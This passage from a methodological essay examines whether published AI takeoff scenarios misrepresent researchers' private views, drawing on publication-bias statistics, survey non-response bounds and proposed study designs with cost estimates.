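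The formula also assumes that authors write about the kind of takeoff they expect. Suppose the field is evenly divided and the publication ratio is 1. If one in five authors who expect a slow takeoff wrote about a fast one instead, because early work matters more in a fast takeoff, 40 percent of published scenarios would be slow.

### Why a steady bias can't create a shift

Suppose the slow share of published scenarios rises from 40 to 75 percent between two dates. The odds then rise 4.5-fold, from 0.67 to 3. If the bias k was the same at both dates, it cancels when we divide the later odds by the earlier ones, so the odds among researchers must also have risen 4.5-fold. A constant bias can make the slow view look too popular at both dates, but it can't cause this rise in the odds.

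If opinion didn't move, k must have risen 4.5-fold. Both could also have changed. If the slow view went from 40 to 60 percent of researchers, its odds rose 2.25-fold, and k need only have doubled to account for the rest. The table shows other combinations, assuming that the slow view began at 40 percent of both researchers and publications.

| Change in k between the two dates | Researchers with the slow view at the later date |
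|---|---|
| None | 75% |
| Doubled | 60% |
| Tripled | 50% |
| Rose 4.5-fold | 40% |
| Rose sixfold | 33% |

In the last row, researchers moved towards expecting a fast takeoff while the publications appeared to show the opposite.

Epidemiologists use the same arithmetic when a study's patients don't represent the population. *The Directions of Selection Bias* (Jiang and Ding, 2016) gives the general relation for an odds ratio, which is the odds of a disease among people who were exposed to something divided by the odds among people who weren't. The odds ratio among the people in the study equals the true one multiplied by a factor that depends on how exposure and disease jointly affect who gets into the study. For takeoff, the later date replaces exposure and the slow view replaces disease, so the factor is the later k divided by the earlier one.

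If researchers can't measure the factor, they can assume a value and divide by it. Jiang and Ding credit this approach to the epidemiologist Sander Greenland. *Quantifying selection bias due to unobserved patients in pharmacoepidemiologic studies* describes the same correction for people with severe COVID-19 who never reached hospital. It suggests taking the missing probabilities from earlier literature or clinical experience, or trying best and worst cases.

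This only works for odds, not for percentage-point changes. With k fixed at 3, a move in opinion from 40 to 60 percent appears in print as 67 to 82 percent, a change of 15 points instead of 20. A move from 10 to 20 percent appears as 25 to 43 percent, a change of 18 points instead of 10. Medical studies that recruit patients by outcome have the same problem. As *The role of the geometric mean in case-control studies* (2022) explains, such studies can recover an odds ratio but not the average difference between two risks.

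### What could change the publication ratio

The 2019 forum commenter's reasons for silence could change k only if their strength changed more for one side than for the other. If people with the slow view kept publishing at the same rate, the other side's output per person would have to fall by 78 percent for k to rise 4.5-fold. MIRI's 2018 decision to keep most research internal could have raised k, although its staff kept discussing takeoff.

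k can more easily change by a large factor when few people write. If believers in a fast takeoff publish five scenarios in one period and two in the next because three authors were busy, k rises 2.5-fold even though nobody's attitude to the subject has changed. One person's decision can also change the count on the slow-takeoff side, as when Christiano chose to write an essay in 2018.

Job changes could also alter k. Suppose 4 percent of people with the slow view publish wherever they work, while people with the fast view publish at a rate of 1 percent in universities and 4 percent at AI companies. If people with the fast view are evenly split between universities and companies, k is 1.6. If 80 percent of them work at companies, k falls to about 1.2, even though the publication rates in each place are the same. Field and colleagues heard that strong believers often move from universities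 to companies, which makes such a change plausible. But company publication rules might cancel the effect, and their interviews don't measure how often anyone publishes.

New outlets could reduce k even if they treat both sides equally. If they added four percentage points to everyone's chance of publishing, the chance would rise from 6 to 10 percent for people with the slow view and from 2 to 6 percent for the others, so the ratio would fall from 3 to 1.67. If the odds of holding the slow view had risen 4.5-fold among researchers over the same period, the odds in print would have risen only 2.5-fold. Jiang and Ding prove a general version of this result. If a later date and the slow view both make publication more likely, and the later date adds the same number of percentage points for both sides, the published record can't exaggerate a shift towards the slow view and will usually understate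 it.

That result is useful because it requires only a judgement about how the pressures changed, not an estimate of k, but that judgement is still difficult for takeoff. A new outlet that accepted gradual scenarios and rejected sudden ones would raise k, and the published record would then exaggerate the shift.

### Changed minds and new people

Even perfectly accurate measurements of opinion at two dates would not show how the change happened. Suppose 40 of 100 researchers expect a slow takeoff. None of the 100 changes their mind, but 200 people join the field, 140 of whom expect a slow takeoff. The share expecting a slow takeoff rises from 40 percent to 60 percent (180 of 300).

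The same rise could come from researchers changing their minds. If nobody joined the field and 20 of the original 60 believers in a fast takeoff switched sides, the slow view would also reach 60 percent. The result would be the same if 30 people switched to the slow view and 10 switched to the fast one. A claim that "researchers have moved towards expecting a slow takeoff" could describe any of these cases, although most readers probably imagine people being persuaded.

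Whether researchers changed their minds or newcomers replaced them matters to anyone who treats the shift as evidence about takeoff itself. If people who had thought about the subject for years changed their minds after reading both sides, that is some reason to think the arguments for slow takeoff are good. If newcomers replaced them, the shift might show only that the field began recruiting from elsewhere, such as university machine-learning departments. The newcomers could also have good reasons for their views, but the shift doesn't show that they had weighed the older arguments.

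New researchers entering the field can also hide changes of mind. If 20 of the original 100 researchers switch to expecting a slow takeoff, the share of that group who expect one rises from 40 to 60 percent. If 200 newcomers then join, and only 30 percent of them expect a slow takeoff, the overall share falls back to 40 percent. Someone comparing surveys from before and after would find no change, even though a third of the researchers who originally expected a fast takeoff had switched.

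Newcomers also complicate the publication ratio because they may be slower to write about the field. In the earlier case, 140 of 200 newcomers hold the slow view, which has 60 percent support overall. If every newcomer is half as likely to publish as an established researcher, whatever their opinion, the slow view accounts for only 55 percent of published scenarios, which gives a k of about 0.81. The published record lags even though nobody in this field treats the two views differently, because the people who publish most joined when opinion was different.

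### People who never answered

People can also decline to answer surveys or give interviews. Economist Charles Manski developed a way to calculate how much this could matter without guessing why they declined. The method finds the lowest possible share of people who hold a given view by assuming that no non-respondents hold it, and the highest by assuming that they all do.

Twenty of Field and colleagues' 25 interviewees ranked the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent AI risks. This result isn't about takeoff speed, but its numbers make the calculation easy. The team had invited 182 people, so 157 opinions are missing. The share of all invitees who agree could be anywhere from 11 percent (20 of 182), if none of those 157 agreed, to 97 percent (177 of 182), if all of them did.

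The gap between these bounds always equals the share of people who didn't answer, here 86 percent. Inviting ten times as many people wouldn't narrow it unless a larger proportion agreed to talk. The bounds also apply only to the 182 people on the list, whom Field and colleagues didn't choose at random.

In *Using Total Margin of Error to Account for Non-Sampling Error*, Dominitz and Manski (2024) applied this reasoning to a presidential poll from the summer of 2024. The pollsters reached 1,532 registered voters, but only about 1.4 percent of those they tried to contact responded. Among respondents who chose one of the two main candidates, Donald Trump had 54.4 percent, with a conventional margin of error of 2.5 points. Making no assumptions about the people who didn't respond, Dominitz and Manski put his support at 50.1 percent, plus or minus 49.3 points.

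Few people would believe that a poll contains as little information as worst-case bounds imply. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) recounts that the statistician William Cochran tried such bounds for surveys in 1953 and abandoned them because they were often so conservative. Manski later applied the idea to many other problems. The bounds are most useful as a starting point, because they show how much a narrower estimate depends on assumptions.

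Dominitz and Manski show how much assumptions about non-respondents can reduce the margin of error. If between 30 and 70 percent of the non-respondents supported Trump, the margin falls to 19.7 points. If support for him was between zero and 10 points lower among non-respondents than among respondents, the estimate becomes 49.5 percent with a margin of 5.1 points. For the interviews, assuming that between 50 and 90 percent of the missing people would have agreed narrows the range to 54 to 89 percent. The claim that most of those invited agreed would then hold, but only because the assumption already counts at least half of the missing people as agreeing.

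Dominitz and Manski recommend the midpoint of the range to pollsters who need a single number, because it limits the largest possible error. For the interviews, the midpoint would be 54 percent, far below the 80 percent among those who answered. But it isn't necessarily the most likely value. *Bounding MrP* (2026), which calculates similar bounds for regional public opinion, points out that such bounds can't show which values inside the range are more defensible.

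A reader who suspects a particular pattern of non-response can instead use the odds formula, replacing the publication ratio with a response ratio. Among the interviewees, the odds of agreement were 4 to 1. If people who agreed were three times as likely to accept the invitation, the odds among everyone invited were 1.33 to 1, meaning 57 percent agreed. Agreement would be a minority view only if the response ratio exceeded 4.

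Worst-case bounds are even less informative about change. The AI Impacts surveys had response rates of 21 percent in 2016 and 15 percent in 2023. If half the respondents held some view in both years, the true share could have been anywhere from 10.5 to 89.5 percent in 2016 and from 7.5 to 92.5 percent in 2023, so support could have risen or fallen by as much as 82 points. For that to happen, non-respondents would have had to go from almost complete agreement to almost complete disagreement, or the reverse, while respondents stayed evenly split. That is very hard to believe, but we can't rule it out without assuming something about the non-respondents.

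### Prolific authors and famous papers

The odds formula counts each author once, but a reading list counts each work. Suppose ten authors expect a slow takeoff and ten expect a fast one. Everyone writes one piece, except for two in the slow group who write six each. The list then has 20 slow-takeoff works and 10 fast-takeoff works, so slow-takeoff works make up 67 percent of the list even though the authors are evenly divided.

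Luskova, Buliskeria and colleagues (2026), in *Publication bias and p-hacking in the effect of COVID-19 on learning*, faced a similar problem when they combined 291 estimates from 42 studies. When comparing groups of estimates, they gave each study the same total weight so that studies with many estimates wouldn't dominate. Removing the 11 most influential estimates reduced the average learning loss only from 0.124 to 0.116 standard deviations.

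A reader of takeoff scenarios could do the same by counting each author once, then separately counting the works without those by the most prolific authors. In the example, counting each author once restores the even split. Excluding the two prolific authors' works leaves eight slow works and ten fast ones, so the apparent majority changes from slow to fast. Both checks are harder in practice when teams of co-authors overlap, as they do for the recent software models.

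Readers who see only the most cited work face a further distortion. Suppose, as before, that opinion is evenly divided and k is 3. If a slow scenario is also twice as likely as a fast one to reach a reader, the odds double to 6 to 1, and 86 percent of the scenarios that reader sees are slow. If authors who expect a slow takeoff also write twice as many works each, the odds reach 12 to 1, or 92 percent.

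A small average advantage in citations can become a large one among the most cited works. Suppose citation counts for fast and slow scenarios each follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, with the slow curve centered half a standard deviation higher. Slow scenarios would then be about 1.4 times as likely as fast ones to pass the citation count of a typical fast scenario, but about 2.9 times as likely to pass a count that only the top 2 percent of fast scenarios reach. Someone who read only the most famous works would see a much more lopsided debate than someone who read everything.

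### Estimating the bias from the publications themselves

Even without seeing any unpublished work, statisticians can sometimes work out how selectively studies were published. *Identification of and correction for publication bias* (Andrews and Kasy, 2017) presents two methods for doing this with experiments and other quantitative studies.

One method compares original studies with their replications. Suppose two teams run the same experiment in the same way. Before any results are selected for publication, a statistically significant original with an insignificant replication should be as common as the reverse. If only the originals go through selection, any imbalance between the two patterns shows how selection works. When the first pattern is ten times as common as the second, significant originals are ten times as likely to be published as insignificant ones.

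The other method compares studies of different precision. If small and large studies cover the same range of true effects, the small studies' estimates should have the same average but more scatter. When statistically insignificant estimates are missing from the small studies, the size of the gap shows how strongly people select against such estimates.

Andrews and Kasy used the replication method to estimate that significant results in experimental economics and psychology were over 30 times as likely to be published as insignificant ones. Using the other method for studies of the minimum wage, they estimated that results showing a significant loss of jobs were about three times as likely to be published as insignificant ones. In research on deworming and children's weight, they estimated that insignificant results were more likely to be published, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule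 out no selection. A k of 3 would therefore have precedent, but these ratios don't make it likely for takeoff, where authors and editors aren't choosing between significant and insignificant results.

Both methods estimate only relative chances of publication, which would be enough to find k. But neither can be applied to takeoff scenarios, because a scenario has no test statistic and the same author can't supply a second, independent one as a replication. Some authors give numerical forecasts, such as Davidson's 50 percent chance of a takeoff lasting under three years. The spread of such a forecast, however, reflects the author's uncertainty, not random error that would shrink in a larger study.

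The basic version of Andrews and Kasy's model assumes that publication depends on the true effect only through the study's result. They show that if publication also depends directly on the true effect, the data aren't enough to separate selection from the spread of true effects without further restrictions. This is a problem for scenarios, where the author's opinion corresponds to the true effect and the concern is that publication depends on that opinion. An evenly divided field with a k of 3 produces the same mixture of scenarios as a field with 75 percent support for the slow view and a k of 1, so no analysis of the mixture alone can distinguish the two.

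The usual tests for publication bias don't suit scenarios, and they wouldn't suit survey percentages either. *Efficacy and safety of nab-paclitaxel*, a review of a cancer drug, explains why they work poorly on proportions. The tests rely on results being clearly positive or negative, and a proportion is neither. A proportion's random error also depends mathematically on its size, so the results can look lopsided even if nobody has withheld any.

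Sensitivity analysis transfers better because it doesn't involve estimating the bias. *Copas-Jackson-type bounds for publication bias over a general class of selection models* (2025) describes an earlier method by the statistician John Copas that recalculates a result for different assumed shares of studies published. Mathur and VanderWeele (2020), in *Sensitivity analysis for publication bias in meta-analyses*, instead treat the publication ratio as unknown. An analyst can try several values for it, or find the one at which the conclusion would fail.

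Luskova and colleagues used this approach to study pupils' learning loss during the pandemic. Their uncorrected average was a loss of 0.14 standard deviations, or about a third of a school year. Assuming that studies that found a significant loss were four times as likely to be published as the rest, one version of the correction roughly halved the average, to 0.068. The confidence interval would include zero if those studies were 8.3 times as likely to be published, and the average itself would fall to zero if they were almost 30 times as likely.

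For takeoff, the odds in the illustrations above give the corresponding thresholds. The conclusion that most researchers hold the slow view fails once k reaches 3, and the conclusion that opinion moved towards that view fails once k has risen 4.5-fold. The first conclusion is much more fragile than the finding that pupils lost learning. Both thresholds also depend on the invented shares of 40 and 75 percent, whereas Luskova and colleagues could start from a public dataset of studies.

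## Collecting data that could settle the question

Anyone who wants to replace the invented numbers needs to know what researchers privately expect, which of them publish, and whether either has changed. At least seven kinds of study could help. Nobody appears to have used any of them to measure bias in the published record on takeoff speed, though a few projects have come close. The costs for each study are rough estimates that cover payments or working hours, but not the salaries of the people in charge.

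### Asking the same people every year

Unlike the AI Impacts surveys, a panel would put the same questions to the same people every year. It should ask about duration, jumps and concentration of power separately, because a researcher can expect any combination of them. The questions might read:

| Topic | Draft question |
|---|---|
| Duration | After AI can first do all the work of AI research without human help, how many years will it take to become far better than the best people at every mental task? Give a low, a middle and a high estimate, and the chance that it never happens. |
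| Jumps | What is the chance that a single new system in that period will bring as much progress as ten years at the earlier pace? |
| Concentration | What is the chance that, at the end of that period, one company or government will have AI that all the others together can't match? |
| Earlier effects | What is the chance that world output will complete a four-year doubling before its first one-year doubling begins? |
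| Label | Would you call the takeoff you expect slow, fast or neither? |

The question about the label comes last so that it can't influence the forecasts. Wording strongly affected answers in past surveys, so each member should get the same version every year.

If researchers are changing their minds, the same people's forecasts will change over time. If newcomers are causing a shift, long-standing members' answers will stay steady and each year's recruits will answer differently from them. If only the vocabulary has changed, more people will choose the word "slow" while their numerical forecasts stay the same.

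A panel that re-surveys the same people needs fewer respondents than surveys that draw a new sample each time. Suppose support for some view rises from 40 to 50 percent. Two separate samples would need about 390 people each to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the rise. In a panel where 15 percent of members switch to the view and 5 percent abandon it, about 155 people would be enough. Paying 250 members $50 each, the amount AI Impacts paid each respondent in 2023, would cost $12,500 a year.

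The main danger is that members drop out. If 15 percent left every year, only 44 percent of the original members would remain after five years, and those with little interest in takeoff would probably leave first. Members might also repeat last year's answers to look consistent. Adding some new people each year and comparing their answers with those of longer-serving members would help reveal both problems.

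The cheapest way to start would be to add these questions to the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel. The panel's existing question about speed covers progress up to 2030, not how long takeoff lasts. The institute would also have to recruit enough AI safety researchers to analyse their answers separately.

### Matching private views to publications

AI Impacts compared surveys with public statements about timelines, but the two came from different people. A better study would compare the same people's private views with their publications, which would estimate the publication ratio, k, directly.

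The researchers would list everyone who works on AI safety or forecasting and search for scenarios each person has published. They would then send one survey link to people who have published a scenario and another to people who haven't, so that each answer would show the respondent's group but not their identity. A k well above 1 would support the suspicion that people who expect a fast takeoff publish less often. A k near 1 would count against it, and a k below 1 would mean the published record exaggerates support for the fast view.

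In the earlier example, 1,000 researchers are evenly divided, and 30 with the slow view and 10 with the fast view have published. If all 1,000 answered a survey, the estimate of k would be 3, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about 1.5 to 6.1. Surveying only the 40 authors and a random 200 of the others would widen the interval slightly, to about 1.4 to 6.7. At $50 per person, it would cost $12,000 instead of $50,000. Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from having only ten authors with the fast view, so surveying more people who haven't published would barely help.

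The study would fail if many of those ten authors refused to answer. Their views may also have changed since publication, so the survey should ask them what they expected when they began writing. A third link could separate people who wrote fast scenarios from those who wrote slow ones, which would show how often people write about a takeoff they don't expect. But people in a group of ten might reasonably doubt that their answers were anonymous.

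#### When people hide their views even in a survey

A list experiment offers more protection. Researchers randomly divide respondents into two groups and give one group four unrelated statements, such as "I have changed employer in the past three years". The other group gets the same four plus a sensitive one, perhaps "I expect AI to overtake humanity within a year of reaching human level". Respondents report only how many statements are true of them. If the averages are 1.8 and 2.2, about 40 percent hold the sensitive view, although nobody has revealed whether they hold it themselves.

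*When to Worry about Sensitivity Bias* (Blair, Coppock and Moor, 2020) reviewed 30 years of such experiments. According to a summary by PoliSciData, the review found that the bias from people hiding their views is often below 10 percentage points and sometimes negligible.

An effect that small would be very hard to find among AI researchers. The counts vary for reasons unrelated to takeoff, and if their standard deviation is 1, detecting a 10-point effect would take more than 3,000 respondents. AI Impacts had 2,778 in its largest survey, and perhaps only a few hundred people work on AI safety. Most of the researchers Field and colleagues interviewed were willing to discuss an intelligence explosion in private, so a direct question in an anonymous survey is probably good enough.

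### Following projects to publication or abandonment

Surveys can measure k but can't easily show where scenarios disappear. To find that out, researchers need a complete list of the projects people started, including unfinished ones.

Franco, Malhotra and Simonovits (2014), in *Publication Bias in the Social Sciences*, found such a list in the archive of TESS, a programme funded by the US National Science Foundation. TESS runs survey experiments on representative samples of Americans for researchers whose proposals pass a competitive review. Franco and colleagues looked up what had happened to the 249 studies from 2002 to 2012, and emailed the researchers behind more than 100 that they couldn't trace. They could analyse 221 of the 249.

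They called a study's results strong if the tests supported all or most of its hypotheses, null if all or most went unsupported, and mixed otherwise.

| Outcome | Null results (48 studies) | Mixed results (82) | Strong results (91) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never written up | 65% | 12% | 4% |
| Written up but not published | 15% | 39% | 34% |
| Published | 21% | 49% | 62% |

Strong results were therefore about three times as likely to be published as null results, which happens to match the k of 3 in the earlier examples. Almost all of the difference arose before any editor saw a paper. Researchers wrote up 96 percent of the strong studies and 35 percent of the null ones, a ratio of 2.7. Of the studies they wrote up, 64 percent of the strong ones and 59 percent of the null ones were published, a ratio of 1.1.

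Twenty-six authors who had abandoned null results explained why. Fifteen thought such results had no chance of publication, even if they personally found them interesting. Nine had given priority to other work. The other two later published papers supporting their original hypotheses, using smaller and less representative samples.

Moniz, Druckman and Freese (2023), in *Knowledge Production Processes*, repeated the exercise with people who applied to TESS between October 2012 and January 2018. They also separated papers that authors never submitted from papers that journals had not accepted, which Franco and colleagues had counted together. Among the 107 projects that TESS accepted, authors had left 28 percent of the statistically insignificant results unwritten, a far smaller share than in the earlier study. Significant results were still about 1.65 times as likely to be published. Once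 authors submitted a paper, however, its chance of publication was almost the same, at 82 percent for significant results and 81 percent for the others.

Some of the improvement may come from a change in measurement, since Moniz and colleagues had no category for mixed results. But the published version, *The file drawer problem in social science survey experiments* (2025), also concludes that the bias has become much smaller and that it still comes from authors who don't write up their results. Moniz and colleagues think many of these authors misjudge what journals will accept.

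A similar study of takeoff could start from grant applications, fellowship projects and workshop proposals. Applicants would record what kind of takeoff they expected, and the researchers would return after about three years to check what each had written, submitted and published. If people who expect a fast takeoff anticipate ridicule or rejection, many of their projects will stop before submission. If referees are the obstacle, they will finish their projects but fail to get them published. If everyone is just busy, both groups will abandon projects at similar rates.

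The study should include applicants who don't get funding, because a funder's preferences could otherwise remove one kind of scenario before the study began. Moniz and colleagues found that 74 percent of rejected applicants continued with their projects. They offered $10 to $25 per reply and got answers for 69 percent of the applications they asked about, so their 544 replies cost at most about $13,600.

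Finding enough projects would be harder than paying for the survey. Detecting a gap as wide as the one Franco and colleagues found would take about 23 projects on each side, but detecting a gap between 50 and 35 percent would take about 170 on each side. Many takeoff scenarios, like Christiano's 2018 essay, appear on blogs and may never have been part of any application. Authors may also change their minds during a project, so the surveyors would need to record their expectations again when it ended.

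### What happens after submission

Even if authors cause most of the bias, referees could add to it. Researchers could check this by studying real review decisions or by running an experiment.

#### Using records of rejected papers

Some machine-learning conferences, including ICLR, publish the reviews of papers they reject. Researchers could search these records for claims about takeoff and compare the acceptance rates of papers that predict a fast takeoff and papers that predict a slow one. If referees dislike the fast view, they will reject papers that defend it more often than equally good papers that defend the slow view. The work might take one person a few weeks.

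Measuring quality is the hard part. *Publication bias in editorial decision making* (2002) made a comparison of this kind for medical manuscripts. Papers with positive results were 1.36 times as likely to be published as papers with negative results. After adjustment for quality and other characteristics, the odds ratio was 1.30, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.87 to 1.96. The difference wasn't statistically significant, but the interval includes a near doubling of the odds.

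Independent readers, given copies with the conclusion removed, would judge quality better than the referees, since a referee who dislikes a paper's conclusion may mark down everything else. Even then, equal acceptance rates wouldn't prove that referees were fair. If authors expect trouble with fast-takeoff papers, they may submit only their best ones, which fair referees would accept more often than average.

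ICLR also probably receives few submissions that forecast a takeoff, perhaps too few to analyze, because it is mainly for research on machine-learning methods. The economics journals where Growiec had difficulty don't publish their rejections, and when an editor rejects a paper without review, there are no referees' reports to study.

#### Sending referees two versions of one paper

An experiment avoids the problem of quality by varying only the conclusion. Mahoney (1977), in *Publication Prejudices*, asked 75 referees to review an invented study of whether rewarding children for an activity reduces their later interest in it. All had reviewed for a journal that championed behaviourist psychology, and behaviourists generally denied that rewards had this effect. Mahoney swapped the labels on two curves so that the same data either supported or contradicted the behaviourist view.

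On a scale from 0 (reject) to 6 (accept), the average recommendation was 3.2 for the version that agreed with the behaviourists and 1.8 for the version that didn't. Referees rated the methods 4.2 and 2.4 respectively, although the methods sections were identical. Mahoney had also accidentally described eight children as divided into groups of three. Only 25 percent of referees noticed this mistake in the version that agreed with the behaviourists, compared with 71 percent in the other version.

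Emerson, Leopold and colleagues (2010) ran a larger experiment, in which referees at two orthopaedic journals reviewed a paper about an invented antibiotic trial. In one version of the paper, one treatment worked better than the other. In the second version, there was no difference. According to Science News' *Journal bias*, 98 percent of referees at one journal recommended publishing the positive version, compared with 71 percent for the no-difference version. At the other journal the figures were 97 and 90 percent, which wasn't a statistically significant difference. Referees also found more of the five deliberate errors in the no-difference version.

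Referees' opinions don't necessarily determine what a journal publishes. An analysis of 855 real manuscripts at the journal with the bigger gap found that it accepted 21 percent of those with positive findings and 23 percent of the rest. Editors may have corrected for the referees' preferences, or authors may have submitted only their best null results. Discover describes a newer experiment that used dummy submissions in psychology and generally found smaller effects than earlier experiments.

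For takeoff, the manuscript could present a growth model in which one estimated number determines how soon AI has large effects on the economy. In the slow version, weaker AI transforms the economy over several years. In the fast version, the economy changes little until AI improves enormously within months. The introduction, methods and data would stay the same. A third version that predicts no takeoff would show whether referees object to a fast takeoff or to the entire subject.

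Suppose the researchers want to detect a difference between 50 percent acceptance for the slow version and 35 percent for the fast one. They accept a 5 percent risk of a false alarm and want an 80 percent chance of finding a real difference, which correspond to the values 1.96 and 0.84 in the standard formula for the size of each group:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.50 × 0.50 + 0.35 × 0.65) / (0.50 − 0.35)² ≈ 167

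A slightly more exact formula gives 170 reviews per version, or about 340 for the two versions. Emerson and colleagues got reviews from 210 of 238 referees, and at that rate the researchers would have to approach about 385 referees. The version with no takeoff would add 170 reviews. Mahoney's groups of about 13 were large enough for the dramatic differences he found, but a study with groups that size would detect a gap between 50 and 35 percent only about one time in eight. Each group would need about 690 referees to detect a gap half as wide.

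A gap between 50 and 35 percent is worth detecting because a similar advantage at each of the three stages, from voicing a view to acceptance, would bring k close to 3.

The biggest drawback would be the time it takes from referees. If each review took five hours, 340 reviews of a paper that nobody intended to publish would take 1,700 hours. Emerson and colleagues told referees that a test manuscript might arrive within the year and let them opt out. Mahoney told his referees about the test only afterwards, and 13 of the 57 who then answered a questionnaire reacted badly, mostly to the deception.

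*The present and future of peer review* points out that people warned about an experiment may behave differently, and that those who consent may be unrepresentative. The investigators in a later trial with sham manuscripts, listed on MedPath, did not register it in advance in case reviewers found out about it. Secrecy would be even harder in a field as small as takeoff forecasting, where a serious paper by unknown authors would attract attention.

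Computer scientists have at least taken part in trials of peer review. *Testing for reviewer anchoring in peer review* (Liu, Jecmen and colleagues, 2024) tested whether reviewers stick too closely to their original scores by showing one group a flawed version of a paper and then a corrected one. *A large scale randomized controlled trial on herding in peer-review discussions* examined how reviewers influence one another. A takeoff experiment would still need carefully chosen reviewers, since economists and AI safety researchers might have opposite biases that cancel each other out.

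### Scenarios written on request

Researchers could also invite a random sample of people to write scenarios for pay, so that the results don't depend on who chooses to volunteer. They would then compare these scenarios with ones that people had published on their own initiative. If people who expect a fast takeoff are less likely to publish their views, fast takeoffs should be more common in the requested scenarios.

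AI Impacts has already done something similar, but for other purposes. *Vignettes Workshop (AI Impacts)* announced an online event on 25 and 26 June 2021, organised by Katja Grace and Daniel Kokotajlo. Participants would write plausible future histories of AI, criticise the unlikely parts of one another's drafts and then revise the drafts. Anyone could attend, even without literary talent or realistic views about the future, and participants could choose whether to add their stories to AI Impacts' collection.

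AI Impacts' *AI Vignettes Project* (2021) mentions two small workshops and says that the group had no systematic method for choosing an unbiased selection of scenarios. Comparing the workshop stories with volunteered scenarios would reveal little, because the workshop participants had also volunteered and the project's collection contains only some of their stories.

*Scenario Forecasting Workshop* describes a later event, which Eli Lifland helped run, where participants wrote scenarios in five stages from the present to superintelligence, then discussed them in groups of three. Twenty-three people filled in the feedback form, but only six agreed to share their scenarios, three of them anonymously. So at least 17 participants wrote scenarios but didn't share them. If the organisers still have the other scenarios and can get permission to code them without releasing them, they could check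 whether the shared ones describe slower takeoffs. This would be the easiest test to run, but with so few scenarios it could detect only a very large difference.

A study should ask each person for a private forecast, then have them write a scenario before any group discussion, because criticism from the group could push everyone towards the same story. Comparing the forecasts with the scenarios would show whether a fast takeoff is harder to write about. If it is, people who expect one will be more likely than others to give up, write vaguely or describe something slower than their own forecast. The instructions should also allow a future with no takeoff, so they shouldn't require every scenario to reach superintelligence.

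A study that paid 60 people $600 each for a day's work would cost $36,000 and would measure the share of fast scenarios to within about 13 percentage points. The result could still mislead if the people with the strongest reasons to stay silent declined to take part, or if authors left parts out of their stories. Kokotajlo left the takeoff out of his unfinished 2021 story, which he posted about six weeks after the workshop he had helped organise.

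### Coding what people have already published

No new survey can recover what AI researchers expected in 2018, but their posts and papers from that time still exist. Someone could collect them and code each one's claims about takeoff. A large corpus would improve on a reading list if it followed a fixed selection rule, such as including every post on certain forums and every paper from certain venues that contains one of a set of search terms. The terms should include descriptions like "recursive self-improvement", since authors don't always use the word "takeoff".

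For each work, two people would separately record how long the author expects takeoff to last, and whether the author expects progress to jump, one project to get far ahead, or weaker AI to transform the world first. They would leave blank anything the author doesn't address. They would also note whether the author is predicting the takeoff, assuming it for the sake of argument, recommending it or describing someone else's view. Without this, they might count *AI 2040: Plan A* as a forecast of slow progress. They should read the whole text, because an abstract can misrepresent the author's position, as Gloor's listing does.

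The coders shouldn't see names or dates, and they should check how often they agree. A simple percentage can overstate their reliability. If two coders each label 70 percent of works "slow", they will agree 58 percent of the time by chance alone. Actual agreement of 80 percent would then give a kappa of only 0.52. Kappa is the usual measure that allows for chance, and a score of 1 means perfect agreement. Experts can overestimate how well they agree. Mahoney's referees predicted an agreement score of 0.72 for their recommendations, but the actual score was 0.30.

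If two coders each spent ten minutes on every work in a set of 1,000, they would need about 330 hours between them. The most useful results would come from people who wrote about takeoff both before and after 2018. If their forecasts moved towards a slow takeoff, some researchers probably changed their minds. If their forecasts stayed the same while newer authors favoured the slow view, the literature changed because different people were writing it.

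A corpus can't show what people who never published believed, and it would also miss deleted posts and private documents. Under the odds formula, inferring private opinion from any count of works requires an estimate of k. The corpus would still supply the published half of the comparison and the list of authors needed for the matched survey.

### Which data to collect first

| Priority | Study | Main thing it would show | Approximate cost |
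|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Survey matched to publications | The publication ratio | $12,000 in payments |
| 2 | Coded corpus | How published views changed, including around 2018 | 330 hours |
| 3 | Yearly panel | Whether individuals change their minds | $12,500 a year |
| 4 | Projects followed to their end | Where scenarios disappear | Up to $14,000 in payments, and about three years |
| 5 | Scenarios on request | Whether the fast view is harder to write about or share | $36,000 |
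| 6 | Records of rejected papers | Whether acceptance rates differ | A few weeks' work |
| 7 | Experiment with referees | Whether the conclusion alone affects referees | At least 1,700 hours of referees' time |

The matched survey comes first because k is the largest unknown and no other study measures it as directly. The corpus is nearly as valuable, and the two are best done together. A panel would take years to produce a trend, but its first round could also serve as the matched survey if researchers planned for that from the start.

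The experiment with referees ranks last, although it would give the most convincing evidence of cause and effect. It ranks last because hardly any of the works that people cite as evidence of a shift went through a journal, and because in both studies of TESS the bias arose almost entirely before submission. The records of rejected papers rank just above it because they are cheap to collect. This order would change if takeoff research moved into academic journals, where referees would have much more influence over what gets published.
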